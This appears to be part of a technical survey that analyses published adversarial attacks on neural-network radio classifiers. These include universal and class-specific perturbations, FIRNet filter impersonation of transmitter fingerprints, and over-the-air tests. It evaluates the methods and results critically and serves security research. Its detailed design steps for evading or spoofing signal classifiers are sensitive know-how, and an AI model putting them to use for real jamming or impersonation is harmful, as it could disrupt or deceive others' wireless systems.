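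When the attacker knew only the channel distribution, the autoencoder did about as well as the simpler principal component. Building the attack on a separately trained copy of the target network made little difference. When the copy had an extra layer of 256 units, however, the attack did about as well as one that ignored the channel, at least at high perturbation-to-noise ratios (PNR). This implies that the other limited-knowledge attacks beat the one that ignored the channel, which would be hard to explain if every sample had its own random phase. The result is some evidence that the simulated fading changed only magnitudes, although other signs suggest that it included phase.

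### Bahramali and colleagues' training with random rotations

Bahramali and colleagues included the unknown phase in training. They used a generator, a neural network that turns a random number z into a perturbation of 128 complex samples. The generator does not receive the signal under attack, so each perturbation is universal.

In each training step, the attacker draws a batch of signals and a value of z, generates a perturbation and scales it down if it exceeds the power limit. The attacker then rotates all the perturbation's samples by the same random angle, as a channel with an unknown phase would. The attacker adds the rotated perturbation to the signals and adjusts the generator to move the classifier's output further from its output on the clean signals. This is expectation over transformation, with phase rotation as the random transformation. Another term in the loss keeps successive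 perturbations different from one another.

Bahramali and colleagues tested the attack on RadioML 2016.10a signals at an SNR of 10 dB, with a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) from −20 to −10 dB. The perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) was therefore −10 to 0 dB, so the perturbation was never stronger than the noise. Accuracy was 69% without an attack, and the plotted accuracies under attack stayed above roughly 45%. The generator did not significantly outperform Sadeghi and Larsson's single universal perturbation. It was nearly as effective against the convolutional target when they trained it on a substitute, a fully connected network with four hidden layers.

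A generator has no inherent advantage in average loss. If J(r) is the average loss that a perturbation r causes over random signals and phases, then the generator's average can't exceed the best single value:

$$\mathbb{E}_z[J(G(z))] \le \max_r J(r)$$

The generator's advantage is that its perturbations are hard to predict. A defender can estimate a fixed waveform from known pilot signals and subtract it, which in the tests brought accuracy back to 67%, close to its level without an attack. The defender tried to counter the generator by training a second one of the same design and subtracting its output. Accuracy fell to 23%, lower than with no defence, presumably because subtracting the wrong waveform adds a second perturbation.

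It is unclear how much the random rotations helped. Bahramali and colleagues always trained their generator with them, so there is no version trained without them for comparison. They describe rotating their own perturbations but don't make clear whether they also rotated Sadeghi and Larsson's. If they did, a waveform designed without regard to phase performed about as well under rotation as one trained for it. If they didn't, the generator matched a method tested with perfect alignment.

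The simulated channel contained only noise and one constant rotation per window, with no multipath, frequency offset or timing offset. Path loss had no effect because the paper defined PSR by the power that reaches the receiver. The paper left experiments on actual wireless systems to future work.

### Substitute networks trained through another channel

When an attacker has to train a substitute network, the channel distorts the perturbation and also makes the attacker's recordings differ from the signals that the target learned from. Kim and colleagues simulated the second effect with their spectrum-sharing radio, which uses 16 complex samples to decide whether another transmitter is active. The attacker records the same transmitter from a different location and labels each recording by listening for whether the target then transmits.

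The target was at a distance of 1 from the transmitter, and the attacker was always 0.5 from the target. The highest success rate fell as the attacker's distance from the transmitter increased from 0.5 to 1.5. At a distance of 1, the attacker's training signals had the same distribution as the target's, yet the attack worked better from 0.5. Clearer recordings nearer the transmitter may have produced a better substitute. Another possible reason is that the attacker transmits only after its own network detects a signal, which it probably does more reliably at close range.

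An attack that used the substitute to calculate the least power needed to change the label also did worse than one that transmitted at full power. Kim and colleagues expect multipath and movement to widen the difference between the substitute and the target classifier in practice.

Expectation over transformation could account for this uncertainty too. The attacker would train several substitutes on signals from different simulated channels, then maximise their average loss. Kim and colleagues didn't try this.

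### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Xing, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity*, measured what randomisation adds to attacks on a related target, networks that identify types of radar jamming from 2,000 complex samples. The jammer perturbs its own transmission, so this is a shared-path attack. All tests were simulated.

The attack takes 20 optimisation steps and averages the gradient over ten random distortions at each step. For each distortion, it cuts the signal at random into three segments, shifts each segment by up to 2% of its length, and then either rotates it by a random angle or adds noise. The table gives the share of undistorted signals that fooled the network used to design the attack and the share that fooled other networks.

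| Randomised during design | Same network | Other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 44% |
| Time shifts only | 86% | 52% |
| Noise or rotation only | 91% | 65% |
| Both, applied to the whole signal at once | 64% | 47% |
| Both, applied separately to three segments | 85% | 67% |

The whole-signal version most resembles a real channel, which usually delays and rotates everything in a short window together. It lowered the attack's success against the network used for the design by 29 percentage points and hardly improved it against others. Most of the improvement on other networks came from distorting the segments independently, which few real channels would do. Averaging over ten distortions instead of one raised success on other networks from 60% to 67% and increased the time per waveform from 0.55 to 0.80 seconds. Averaging over twenty raised success to 69% but took 1.72 seconds.

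Xing and colleagues then took 256 adversarial waveforms that had fooled the network without distortion, shifted them by up to 30 samples and rotated their phase by up to half a turn in either direction. To separate the effect of the attack from that of the distortion, they counted only signals that the network still identified correctly when distorted but not attacked. Their attack succeeded every time, while the success rate of older attacks fell to about 72% at some settings. Even the older attacks kept much of their effect because the perturbation and the signal travelled the same path and so stayed aligned. The test doesn't show that the attack would survive a random phase difference between the perturbation and the signal.

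Some perturbations may tolerate fading without such training. Ho and colleagues simulated attacks on radios built from neural networks. Their universal perturbations still caused extra errors when the channel changed from noise alone to Rician fading, or when the receiver's estimate of its channel was wrong.

Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, transmitted an adversarial waveform over the air to attack an object detector, a network that locates drone transmissions in a spectrogram (an image of signal strength by time and frequency). They optimised a repeating waveform of 65,536 samples, shifting it in time by a random amount at each training step, so that the attacker could transmit it in a continuous loop without synchronising with the drone. They also optimised it on several detector designs at once.

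In an over-the-air test in an office, the drone was 3, 5 or 7 metres from the receiver, and the attacker's power was adjusted so that the attack arrived 10 dB below the signal, as in the digital tests. Without the attack, the five detectors missed between 0.2% and 9.6% of the drone's transmissions. With it, three detectors missed at least 99.5% at every distance. A fourth missed all transmissions at 5 and 7 metres but only 71.5% at 3 metres, and the fifth missed 88% to 91%. The detectors still mostly detected other drones.

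The digital and radiated results use different metrics, so comparing them doesn't show how much performance changes between simulation and transmission over the air. The digital results, which look weaker, use average precision, which counts detections at any confidence. The radiated test counted only detections above a confidence of 0.4. Gazit and colleagues also didn't radiate a waveform designed without random shifts, so the contribution of the shifts is unknown.

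Their training included no random phase or fading for the perturbation. The attack may have worked without these because the detector uses spectrograms, which keep only the strength of each frequency component. The perturbation's phase therefore matters only where it overlaps the drone's signal in both time and frequency. A modulation classifier that takes I/Q samples receives the phase of every sample, so it is harder to attack from a transmitter that isn't synchronised with the signal.

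## Northeastern University's attacks through multipath channels

Kim and colleagues simulated a channel with no echoes, in which each sample had its own coefficient. Restuccia and colleagues, at Northeastern University, designed attacks for channels with echoes and presented two of them at a workshop in July 2020. In both, the attacker knows the classifier's parameters. *Hacking the Waveform* (Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues, 2020) added an over-the-air test on real radios and an attack that needs only the classifier's output. A journal version followed in 2022. The modulation results all come from simulated channels, with Rayleigh fading or no fading. The over-the-air test instead attacked a classifier that identifies individual transmitters.

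### Jamming a signal or reshaping one

Restuccia and colleagues represent each radio path with the multipath filter introduced earlier, whose complex coefficients engineers call taps.

In the jamming attack, someone else is already transmitting a signal s. The attacker sends a waveform r from a second radio, so this is a separate-path attack. As before, $h_a$ is the attacker's channel. The waveform repeats a short pattern until it covers the whole signal. Restuccia and colleagues don't assume that the pattern lines up with the signal.

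In the other attack, waveform synthesis, the attacker is the only one transmitting. The attacker takes an ordinary signal b, such as part of a Wi-Fi packet, and passes it through a filter φ before sending it, so the classifier receives

$$x = h_a * \varphi * b + n$$

A filter with a single tap of j/2 halves the signal's amplitude and shifts its phase by 90°. Further taps add delayed copies of the signal, like echoes. The change travels the same path as the signal, and the attacker can apply the same taps to any message instead of computing a new perturbation for each window. A linear filter also can't create frequencies that the original signal lacks, so a receiver would remove little of the change by filtering out everything outside the signal's band.

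### Optimising over several waveforms

A jammer can't measure the other transmitter's channel, and the message keeps changing. Restuccia and colleagues therefore look for one waveform that works on average over S received windows. With $p_y$ for the probability that the classifier assigns to the true class, the untargeted attack solves

$$\min_r \; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_y(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{BER}(x_i) \le B_{\max}, \quad \lVert r \rVert^2 \le P$$

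The limit on the bit error rate (BER) keeps the signal decodable. A receiver that detects interference may change frequency, which would end the attack.

For a targeted attack, the jammer maximises the target label's probability minus the true label's. If the target's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.4 but the true label has the other 0.6, the classifier still chooses the true label. The synthesis attack also maximises the target's probability, and subtracts the probability of the attacker's own class if the classifier has learned that class.

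The algorithm enforces each limit with a penalty and raises the penalty's weight for as long as the waveform breaks that limit. Restuccia and colleagues report that these optimisations took about 26 hours, so an attacker would have to prepare the waveform well in advance. In the modulation tests, the only limit they describe is on the waveform's amplitude. They explained at the workshop that they couldn't report bit error rates because their datasets were static.

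### The gradient through the channel

The attacker needs to know how each transmitted sample affects the classifier's output, but backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the effect of each received sample. Let g[n] be the gradient with respect to received sample n, written as a complex number as before.

The channel links the received samples to the transmitted ones. In a channel with K taps, the transmitted sample r[m] affects received samples m to m + K − 1, each through a different tap. The chain rule multiplies the slopes along each route and adds the routes together:

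$$\nabla_{r[m]}\, p = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} h_{a,k}^{*}\, g[m+k]$$

If the channel has a direct path with gain 1 and an echo one sample later with gain 0.5j, the gradient for r[m] is g[m] − 0.5j g[m+1]. The conjugate reverses the echo's 90° phase shift, so the attacker chooses each sample for its combined effect on both arrivals. This is Kim and colleagues' matched direction, $H_a^H g$, except that the matrix includes echoes and is no longer diagonal. If the pattern repeats, the attacker also sums these gradients over every position where the same sample recurs.

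For the synthesis attack, let u = $h_a * b$ be the attacker's signal as it would arrive without the filter. Tap m of the filter multiplies a copy of u delayed by m samples, so

$$\nabla_{\varphi_m}\, p = \sum_n u^{*}[n-m]\, g[n]$$

A tap's gradient is large when its delayed copy of the signal resembles the direction of change to which the output is most sensitive. The equation printed in both *Hacking the Waveform* and the journal version instead sums over all the taps, which would give every tap the same gradient. This is probably a misprint, because the same group's *DeepRadioID* (2019), which filters signals to help a classifier recognise them, gives a separate derivative for each tap.

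Both gradients depend on the attacker's channel, $h_a$. An attacker who doesn't know it could average over simulated channels. Restuccia and colleagues write that a single filter can serve several channel conditions, but they don't say whether the fading in their tests differed from the fading they used to design the filter. *Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (2025) compares attacks on transmitter identification that were trained under four channel models. The attacks trained with multipath also worked well on the other channels, but the one trained with noise alone did not. On two of the models, success still dropped markedly when the direct path was weak compared with the echoes.

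### Simulated results on 24 modulations

The attacks targeted a convolutional network trained on RadioML 2018.01A. Without an attack, the network was 60% accurate, compared with about 4% for random guessing among the 24 classes. Its accuracy was probably this low because O'Shea and colleagues included very noisy signals in the dataset, with Es/N0 as low as −20 dB.

Restuccia and colleagues applied the simulated fading only to the attacker's waveform. Their "high SNR" setting has no path loss and their "low SNR" setting has 20 dB, so both terms describe the attacker's link, not the quality of the signal under attack. Without fading, the untargeted jamming attack cut accuracy by up to a factor of three, to about 20%. With high-SNR fading, it roughly halved accuracy, to about 30%. If the two figures are for similar waveforms, fading reduced the accuracy loss from about 40 percentage points to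 30.

The power used in these attacks is harder to establish because the papers give the waveform's maximum amplitude, ε, instead of a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR). If the signals had unit power and the attacker transmitted at full amplitude throughout, an ε of 0.2 would correspond to a PSR of −14 dB without path loss, and 0.6 to about −4 dB. In the low-SNR tests, ε went as high as 30, and a waveform that strong could arrive with nine times the signal's power even after losing 20 dB in transit. Restuccia and colleagues don't compare their waveforms with noise of equal power, so the attack may work partly as ordinary jamming at the highest settings.

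In the targeted tests, the repeating pattern was two or eight samples long. A waveform that repeats every eight samples contains at most eight frequencies, spaced an eighth of the sample rate apart. Echoes change the strength and phase of each frequency but can't smear the pattern, and a timing error can shift it to only eight positions. These patterns should therefore survive multipath fairly well. A receiver's filter would do more damage. For example, a filter matched to Flowers and colleagues' signals would remove every component of the eight-sample pattern except the one at zero frequency.

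The targeted attack could make the classifier mistake signals for most digital modulations, including on-off keying and the phase-shift and QAM families. It rarely succeeded when the target label was FM, any of the four forms of AM, or Gaussian minimum-shift keying (GMSK), a smoothed form of frequency-shift keying. O'Shea and colleagues note that AM and FM differ greatly in structure from the other classes, and that their network could recognise them even in heavy noise. FM and GMSK also have a constant amplitude. A weak repeating pattern can't remove the amplitude changes from a QAM signal, which may be why the attacker couldn't get one classified as FM or GMSK.

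The synthesis attack used filters with four or eight taps and an ε of 0.2. The classifier almost never gave the filtered signals their original label. Without fading, the attacker could also make the classifier label them as many other modulations.

### The radiated test and the replay experiment

The radio test's 97% success rate was against a fingerprinting classifier, but readers can easily take it for a modulation result because the abstracts of the longer versions list the modulation dataset and the radio test close together. The classifier had learned to tell apart five radios of the same model, all sending the same Wi-Fi signal. The testbed had 64 antennas hanging from the ceiling of an office of about 208 square metres. This matches Northeastern University's *Arena*, which has 24 synchronised radios, but the paper doesn't say whether the radios in this test shared a clock.

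The receiver equalised each packet using Wi-Fi's known training sequences, then passed 288 samples to the network. The impostors' 20% success rate with their own signals is what chance would give with five classes. Replaying recordings raised it to 30%, still well below the genuine radios' 59%.

A replayed signal travels over two paths, first from the genuine radio to the eavesdropper that records it and then from the attacker to the receiver. Fingerprinting classifiers can be very sensitive to such changes in the channel. Al-Shawabka, Restuccia and colleagues studied this sensitivity in *Exposing the Fingerprint*. *WiSig* (2021), which introduces a dataset of Wi-Fi recordings, cites a fall in accuracy from 85% to 9% when the same transmitter was tested in a different channel.

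These findings fit Restuccia and colleagues' view that the channel spoiled the replay. But if the attacker replayed the whole packet, its training sequence had travelled over the same two paths, and the equaliser would have removed much of the paths' combined effect. It could not have removed all the imperfections of the eavesdropper's receiver and the attacker's transmitter. The experiment shows that an accurate recording isn't enough to reproduce fine details at the classifier's input. This is relevant to modulation classifiers because adversarial perturbations also depend on fine details, although a replayed QPSK signal would normally still be recognisable as QPSK.

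### Training on feedback from the receiver

Copying a filter from another radio doesn't help an impostor. In *DeepRadioID*'s radiated tests, an impostor's average score fell from 12% to 6% when it used a genuine radio's filter. *DeepFIR* (2020) also reports that a filter tuned to one radio's channel doesn't let another radio impersonate it.

The black-box attack, FIRNet, learns a filter for the attacker's own radio and channel. It starts with a filter that leaves the signal almost unchanged, then repeats these steps:

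1. Choose a batch of Wi-Fi signals and a genuine radio for each one to imitate.
2. Filter the signals and transmit them.
3. Obtain the probabilities that the classifier assigns to each radio.
4. Adjust the taps to raise the probability of the chosen radio.

The probabilities in step 3 include the effects of the attacker's hardware, the channel and the receiver's processing, so the attacker can compensate for all three without measuring any of them separately.

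How the attacker carries out step 4 is less clear. Restuccia and colleagues say the attacker can minimise the loss by gradient descent, but the classifier's output alone doesn't supply a gradient. An attacker could estimate one by changing each tap slightly and transmitting again. For a filter with 20 complex taps, the attacker would have to test 40 numbers at every step, and the channel would have to stay nearly constant throughout. Restuccia and colleagues also don't state in their results whether each training step used a new transmission.

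The attacker needs to see the output of the receiver's classifier. If the receiver doesn't reveal it, Restuccia and colleagues suggest using the fraction of packets that the receiver doesn't acknowledge as the loss. This would work only if the receiver's decision to acknowledge a packet depended on the classifier. They don't report testing this method, and it couldn't be used against a silent interceptor, which sends no acknowledgements.

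FIRNet uses ε to limit the filter taps. It failed with an ε of 0.1, because the classifier assigned all its signals to the same radio. The attack succeeded 79% of the time with an ε of 1, and 97% of the time with 20 taps and an ε of 10. The classifier identified impostors as the radios they imitated far more often than it identified the genuine radios correctly. This suggests that the filter found distortions that the classifier associated with each radio even more strongly than that radio's own imperfections.

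### What large filter settings may cost

A filter that changes the classifier's decision may also make the data harder to decode. *DeepRadioID* measured this effect over the air by applying random filter values to the data part of QPSK Wi-Fi packets. The receiver knew the filter and reversed it. The packet error rate rose by about 6% at an ε of 0.5 and by less than 1% at values below 0.2. FIRNet's successful settings were 2 and 20 times the largest ε in that test, and its receiver didn't know the filter.

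In *DeepRadioID*, ε limits how far the real or imaginary part of each filter tap can move from the value that leaves a signal unchanged. If FIRNet uses the same definition, a one-tap filter can rotate a signal by up to 14° at an ε of 0.2 and up to 45° at 0.5, which puts QPSK symbols exactly on the boundary between two decisions. At an ε of 1 or more, the limit no longer prevents the filter from causing errors in every symbol.

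Restuccia and colleagues argue that the actual distortion was small, because the average taps after training stayed below one. But a filter that leaves the signal unchanged has a first tap of 1 and zeros everywhere else, so even a second tap of 0.5 would add an echo with a quarter of the signal's power. Their formula for QPSK bit errors accounts for the filter's effect on the signal's energy, but not for the interference between symbols that such an echo causes.

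If the attacker filters the whole packet, including the training sequence, the receiver's equaliser treats the filter as part of the channel and largely removes it, which would leave the classifier little to react to. If the attacker filters only the data, the change reaches both the classifier and the decoder. Restuccia and colleagues don't say which they did. They found that the synthesis attack caused no extra bit errors in recorded aircraft signals, which use a simple on-off code, but they report no bit or packet error rate for the radio test in which the filter reached 97%.

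## Intellisense's software-defined-radio test with synchronised clocks

In 2022 Sandler and colleagues at Intellisense Systems sent adversarial perturbations between two software-defined radios and measured their effect on a modulation classifier. Restuccia and colleagues' earlier radio test had attacked a classifier that identifies individual transmitters rather than modulation types. Sandler and colleagues believed they were the first to broadcast such attacks over a real line-of-sight channel, although *Low-Interception Waveform* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2022) had reported a hardware test a month earlier.

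Intellisense's main scenario is a shared-path attack that hides the modulation from an interceptor or a reactive jammer. In one other test, a second radio sent the perturbation. The team designed the waveforms and ran some tests in simulation, but the accuracy and bit-error results below are from over-the-air tests unless described as simulated.

### One stored waveform for each modulation

A transmitter has little time to compute a perturbation for each window. At 10 million samples a second, a window of 1,024 samples lasts about a tenth of a millisecond, and even a single-step gradient attack has to run the network forwards and backwards once in that time. Sandler and colleagues therefore prepared their waveforms in advance. They made both universal perturbations and class-specific ones, with one waveform for each modulation. The transmitter knows which modulation it is using, so it can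 look up the matching waveform and add it to the signal.

Let $J_y(r)$ be the average loss that waveform r causes on signals of modulation y, and let $\pi_y$ be that modulation's share of the signals. For the same power budget,

$$\max_r \sum_y \pi_y J_y(r) \;\le\; \sum_y \pi_y \max_{r} J_y(r)$$

The left side is the best result that one universal waveform can achieve, and the right side allows a separate choice for each modulation. The right side can't be smaller, because the universal waveform is always one of the choices. Choosing separately helps when a universal waveform pushes most signals towards the same label, say 16-QAM, because that waveform does nothing useful against signals that really are 16-QAM.

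Sandler and colleagues found that class-specific perturbations were significantly more effective than fully universal ones and required almost no extra computation. These attacks aimed only to cause some wrong label. To force a particular wrong label, an attacker still had to compute a perturbation for each input, and the researchers found no fast substitute.

A separate transmitter can use a class-specific waveform only if it knows the modulation. The communicating pair could tell an ally the modulation in advance, but a hostile jammer would have to identify it first or use the weaker universal waveform.

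### Random phase during design

Sandler and colleagues found it "critical" to give the signals random phase offsets while generating the perturbations. Without this step, the perturbations were not effective on a physical channel. For modulation y, the design problem can be written as

$$r_y = \arg\max_{\lVert r \rVert^2 \le P} \; \mathbb{E}_{s,\alpha}\big[ L\big(f(e^{j\alpha}s + r),\, y\big) \big]$$

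where s is a random signal of that modulation and α is a random angle. This is expectation over transformation with phase as the transformation, much as in Bahramali and colleagues' simulations, except that here the signal rotates and the perturbation stays fixed.

The need for random phases is less obvious when the signal and perturbation share a path, because they rotate together, and Sandler and colleagues had also trained their network on rotated signals. The perturbations still needed random phases, which suggests that the network's sensitivity to them varied with the phase of the input.

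### The radios, the classifier and the signals

The two radios were an Ettus Research X300 and an Ettus Research N200. They operated at a carrier frequency of 5 GHz with a bandwidth of 10 MHz. Sandler and colleagues placed them 4 to 16 feet (1.2 to 4.9 metres) apart and also tested one position without a line of sight. A cable synchronised the radios' clocks, which removed any carrier frequency offset.

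The classifier was a residual network, or ResNet, a convolutional network with shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, which makes networks with many layers easier to train. O'Shea and colleagues had adapted the design to radio in a version with about 236,000 parameters, and it outperformed their more conventional convolutional network at classifying 24 modulations.

Sandler and colleagues used two datasets, RadioML and one they generated themselves. They transmitted only RadioML signals with an SNR above 25 dB, which suggests they used the 2018.01A version, because the 2016 dataset stops at 18 dB. RadioML doesn't record the bits that its digital signals carry, and some of its modulations are analogue and carry none. They therefore generated the second dataset from known messages so that they could count decoding errors as well as wrong labels.

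The RadioML signals had already been through a simulated or real channel before the perturbation was added. Transmitting them put the signals through a second channel, while the perturbation went through only one. The test still exposes the perturbation to a real radio link, but the received signals differ from those of an ordinary transmitter, whose signal and perturbation would both start out undistorted.

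### Accuracy after transmission

Between simulation and reception at 4 feet, the classifier's accuracy on RadioML signals fell by 5.4% without the attack and by 3.7% with it. Reading these as percentage points and rearranging the terms of the simulation-to-air gap gives

$$\text{gap} = (A_{\text{sim, clean}} - A_{\text{air, clean}}) - (A_{\text{sim, attacked}} - A_{\text{air, attacked}}) = 5.4 - 3.7 = 1.7$$

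The attack therefore removed 1.7 points less accuracy on the air than in simulation, although the interceptor was less accurate on the air both with and without the attack. For example, if the simulated accuracies were 90% without the attack and 40% with it, they would be 84.6% and 36.3% after transmission. The attack would then remove 48.3 points instead of 50, but the share of wrong labels under attack would rise from 60% to 63.7%. The additional wrong labels help a transmitter that wants to hide its modulation, whether the perturbation or the radio link caused them.

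Even the 1.7-point gap may not mean that the perturbation weakened. A classifier under attack has fewer correct labels to lose, so if transmission had spoiled the same proportion of them with and without the attack, accuracy under attack would have fallen by less than the 5.4 points lost on clean signals. It would have fallen by 3.7 points if the simulated accuracy under attack were 69% of the clean accuracy. At a lower ratio, such as the example's 40% under attack and 90% clean, the same assumption predicts a gap of 3 points, more than the researchers measured.

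The calculation also depends on whether "5.4%" and "3.7%" are percentage points or relative changes. Percentage points are the more natural reading for a comparison of accuracies. If the figures were relative changes, the same example would give losses of 4.9 and 1.5 points, a gap of 3.4 points. Neither reading suggests that the perturbation lost much of its effect.

Sandler and colleagues attribute the initial fall in accuracy to training the classifier only on simulated data. O'Shea and colleagues' simulation-trained networks had also lost accuracy over the air, and retraining their final layers on received signals recovered about 10 points. An interceptor could retrain its classifier the same way, and changing the network's parameters might also weaken perturbations computed for the original. Sandler and colleagues didn't retrain their classifier on signals sent over the air.

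### Why distance made little difference

Beyond 4 feet, accuracy fell by less than another 1%, with or without the attack, although received power dropped by 11.8 dB over the range of the tests. If both changes are in percentage points, the gap at the longer distances was between 0.7 and 2.7 points.

The drop in power from 4 to 16 feet is close to the 12 dB expected in free space, where received power falls with the square of distance. With Kim and colleagues' path-loss exponent of 2.7, the drop would have been 16 dB. The match with free space suggests that the direct path dominated, at least where there was a line of sight.

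At this sample rate, echoes in a small room also barely distort the spectrum, so a single gain a and phase θ describe the channel fairly well:

$$x[k] \approx a\, e^{j(\theta + 2\pi f k)}\,(s[k] + r[k]) + n[k]$$

In this test, each term was either absent or something the attack or classifier could handle. The clock cable set the frequency offset f to zero. Rescaling the window, as O'Shea and colleagues do, removes the gain a. The researchers had prepared for an unknown θ by using random phases. The noise n was weak because they chose high-SNR signals and kept the radios close together.

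Increasing the distance from 4 to 16 feet may have lowered the SNR only slightly. Suppose a recording has an SNR of 25 dB, and the receiver at 4 feet adds noise 40 dB below the signal. The overall SNR is then 24.9 dB. At 16 feet, the signal and the recorded noise are both 11.8 dB weaker, so the receiver's own noise is only 28.2 dB below the signal. The overall SNR is then 23.3 dB, a drop of 1.6 dB.

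An interceptor in the field would usually be much further away than 16 feet. At one kilometre, free-space loss alone would be 46 dB greater. A stronger transmitter could compensate for this, but buildings, terrain and moving objects would create echoes and fading that were weak or absent in the laboratory.

The position without a line of sight offers some evidence about such conditions, but it was only one position at short range. Sandler and colleagues limit their conclusions to line-of-sight channels and leave channels without a line of sight to future work.

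### Noise as a control and as an obstacle

A perturbation can cause errors simply by adding power to the signal, whatever its waveform. To test for this effect, the researchers transmitted signals from their own dataset with two controls, Gaussian noise of the same magnitude as the perturbation and the perturbation with its samples in random order. The adversarial waveform lowered accuracy substantially, but neither control did.

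Shuffling preserves the power and every sample value, so the attack must depend on the order of the samples. But shuffling also flattens the spectrum. If most of the original perturbation's power was in the signal's band, the shuffled version would have had less power there, as would the Gaussian noise if it covered the full bandwidth. A test with noise filtered to match the perturbation's spectrum would separate the effect of its frequencies from the effect of its exact waveform.

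Sandler and colleagues also simulated channel noise, adding it after the perturbation. As the noise grew, universal perturbations, the kind practical to transmit in real time, lost their effect sooner than perturbations computed for individual inputs. The likely reason is that, at equal power, an input-specific perturbation moves the input further past the classifier's decision boundary, so noise is less likely to push it back.

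The radiated tests largely avoided this weakness. At an SNR of 25 dB, a perturbation 14 dB below the signal is still 11 dB above the noise. At 10 dB, roughly the SNR of O'Shea and colleagues' radio recordings, it would be 4 dB below the noise. RadioML 2018.01A covers SNRs from −20 to 30 dB, but Sandler and colleagues transmitted only signals from the top tenth of that range, so their results provide little evidence about an interceptor with poor reception.

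### The cost to the intended receiver

For the radiated bit-error test, the researchers set the perturbation 14 dB below the signal, which is 4% of the signal's power and 20% of its amplitude. On the scale used earlier for Flowers and colleagues' simulations, a typical displacement is 0.20. This is within the margins for QPSK, 8PSK and 16-QAM, though noise or an unusually large displacement can still cause an error. The margin for 64-QAM is only 0.15, so the perturbation alone could cause many errors. The measured error rates rose with the number of states, as expected from these margins.

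Averaged over the modulations, the perturbation raised the bit error rate by less than 1% compared with Gaussian noise of equal power. This comparison measures any extra harm from the perturbation's adversarial shape, but not the harm from the added power. Measuring the total increase in bit errors from hiding the modulation would require comparing the perturbed signal with the clean one. Averaging also hides differences between modulations, which matter because a transmitter normally uses one at a time.

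Even a small rise in the bit error rate can matter without error correction. A 1,500-byte packet contains 12,000 bits, so an increase of 0.1 percentage points adds 12 wrong bits on average.

In simulation, too, the perturbations caused slightly more decoding errors than Gaussian noise of equal power, especially at high SNRs. Sandler and colleagues suggest that the repeating perturbation may create beat frequencies, or that changes that mislead the classifier may also tend to mislead a decoder. If the second explanation is right, improving the attack on the interceptor could increase decoding errors at the intended receiver, and the design would have to limit those errors explicitly, as the Virginia Tech researchers' adversarial residual network does.

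### A separate, unsynchronised transmitter

The last test was a separate-path attack, which the researchers call "smart jamming". It would suit devices that can't alter their own transmitted waveform.

The X300 broadcast the perturbation while the N200 transmitted and received the RadioML signals, using separate antennas in view of the X300. Random delays between the two transmissions kept the perturbation out of alignment with the signal. Sadeghi and Larsson had shown in software that a universal perturbation could still work after a circular shift, but in this test the shifted perturbation also travelled over its own radio path.

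The attack remained effective without the alignment of a shared path. Sandler and colleagues describe the loss in effectiveness, compared with sending both waveforms from one device, as "moderate" in their results and as a "minor penalty" in their conclusions.

The test probably included many different phases between signal and perturbation, even though the clocks were linked and the antennas stood still. O'Shea and colleagues gave each synthetic signal in their simulations a random carrier phase. If the transmitted RadioML signals varied in the same way, the perturbation's phase relative to the signal also changed from one signal to the next. The loss of accuracy would then have come from the network's nonlinearity, because random phases cancel the perturbation's first-order effect.

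The signal itself, however, was unusually easy to receive. Sandler and colleagues had only two radios, so one had to act as both transmitter and interceptor. The same oscillator set its frequency for sending and receiving, and its two antennas were probably close together. In a real attack, the transmitter and interceptor would be separate devices, farther apart and with different clocks.

This geometry also affects the ratio of perturbation power to signal power. If the N200's antennas were 20 centimetres apart and the X300 was 1.2 metres away, for example, the perturbation would arrive about 16 dB weaker than the signal, assuming equal transmit power and similar antennas. In the field, the attacker might be closer to the interceptor than the transmitter is, or much further away, and would have to set its power without measuring the power received at the interceptor.

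Sandler and colleagues conclude that smart jamming can defeat modulation classifiers with much less power than ordinary jamming and without impeding friendly communication. The noise controls support the claim about power, at least when the signal and perturbation share a path. The claim about friendly communication rests on the bit-error test with the perturbation 14 dB below the signal. The separate-transmitter test used RadioML signals, whose messages are unknown, so it couldn't measure the intended receiver's error rate. A friendly receiver closer to the jammer than to the transmitter could experience much stronger interference.

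### What free-running clocks would change

None of the tests used free-running clocks. Ettus Research's *USRP X300 and X310 X Series* (2019) lists the X300's internal reference as accurate to 2.5 parts per million, and its *N200/N210* lists about the same figure for the N200. If the two radios were off by that much in opposite directions, their carriers would differ by 5 parts per million, which is 25 kHz at 5 GHz, or 0.25% of a 10 MHz sample rate. In Flowers and colleagues' simulations of a shared path, an offset of only 0.1% raised classification accuracy on attacked signals by about 10%.

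At a frequency offset of 0.25% of the sample rate, the received waveform rotates 2.56 times during a window of 1,024 samples. Designing a perturbation to withstand random phase offsets doesn't prepare it for this rotation if each offset stays constant over the window. The rotation might weaken the attack more than it harms the classifier. O'Shea and colleagues found that adding frequency offsets to the simulated signals improved their ResNet's accuracy, and they thought this was because the rotation made the network less likely to overfit. An attacker could respond by including random frequency offsets when designing the perturbation.

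When the signal and the perturbation travel on separate paths, the rotation also changes the angle between them within the window. If the perturbation's effect is spread evenly over 1,024 samples, an offset of 0.25% would leave at most about 12% of the first-order effect, even with the best starting phase.

Better oscillators would help. The X300's optional GPS-disciplined oscillator is accurate to 20 parts per billion even when it isn't locked to GPS. Two radios with that accuracy would differ by at most 200 Hz at 5 GHz, which would rotate the perturbation by only about 7° over the same window. An ally could fit both transmitters with such oscillators, but a hostile jammer has no control over the target's clock. It could instead estimate the carrier frequency from the target's signal and adjust its own. The attacker can measure this frequency difference, unlike the channel to a silent interceptor,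 but the estimate would have to be accurate to a few hundredths of a part per million to match the better oscillators.

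## Other hardware tests against modulation classifiers

Sandler and colleagues tested one pair of radios in one laboratory, with a cable linking their clocks. Three other papers and a master's thesis, published between 2022 and 2025, also describe attacks on modulation classifiers in systems built with radio hardware. In all four, the classifier became less accurate under attack. The descriptions omit much of the set-up and usually don't give the accuracy on unattacked signals in the same session, so it is harder to tell how much of the loss came from a perturbation sent over the air.

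### The low-interception waveform

Xie and colleagues at the China Academy of Space Technology and Xiangtan University wanted to hide a transmitter's modulation from an interceptor while letting a friendly receiver still decode the message. They used a shared-path attack against the interceptor's classifier, a ResNet that reached about 94% accuracy on clean RadioML 2018.01A signals.

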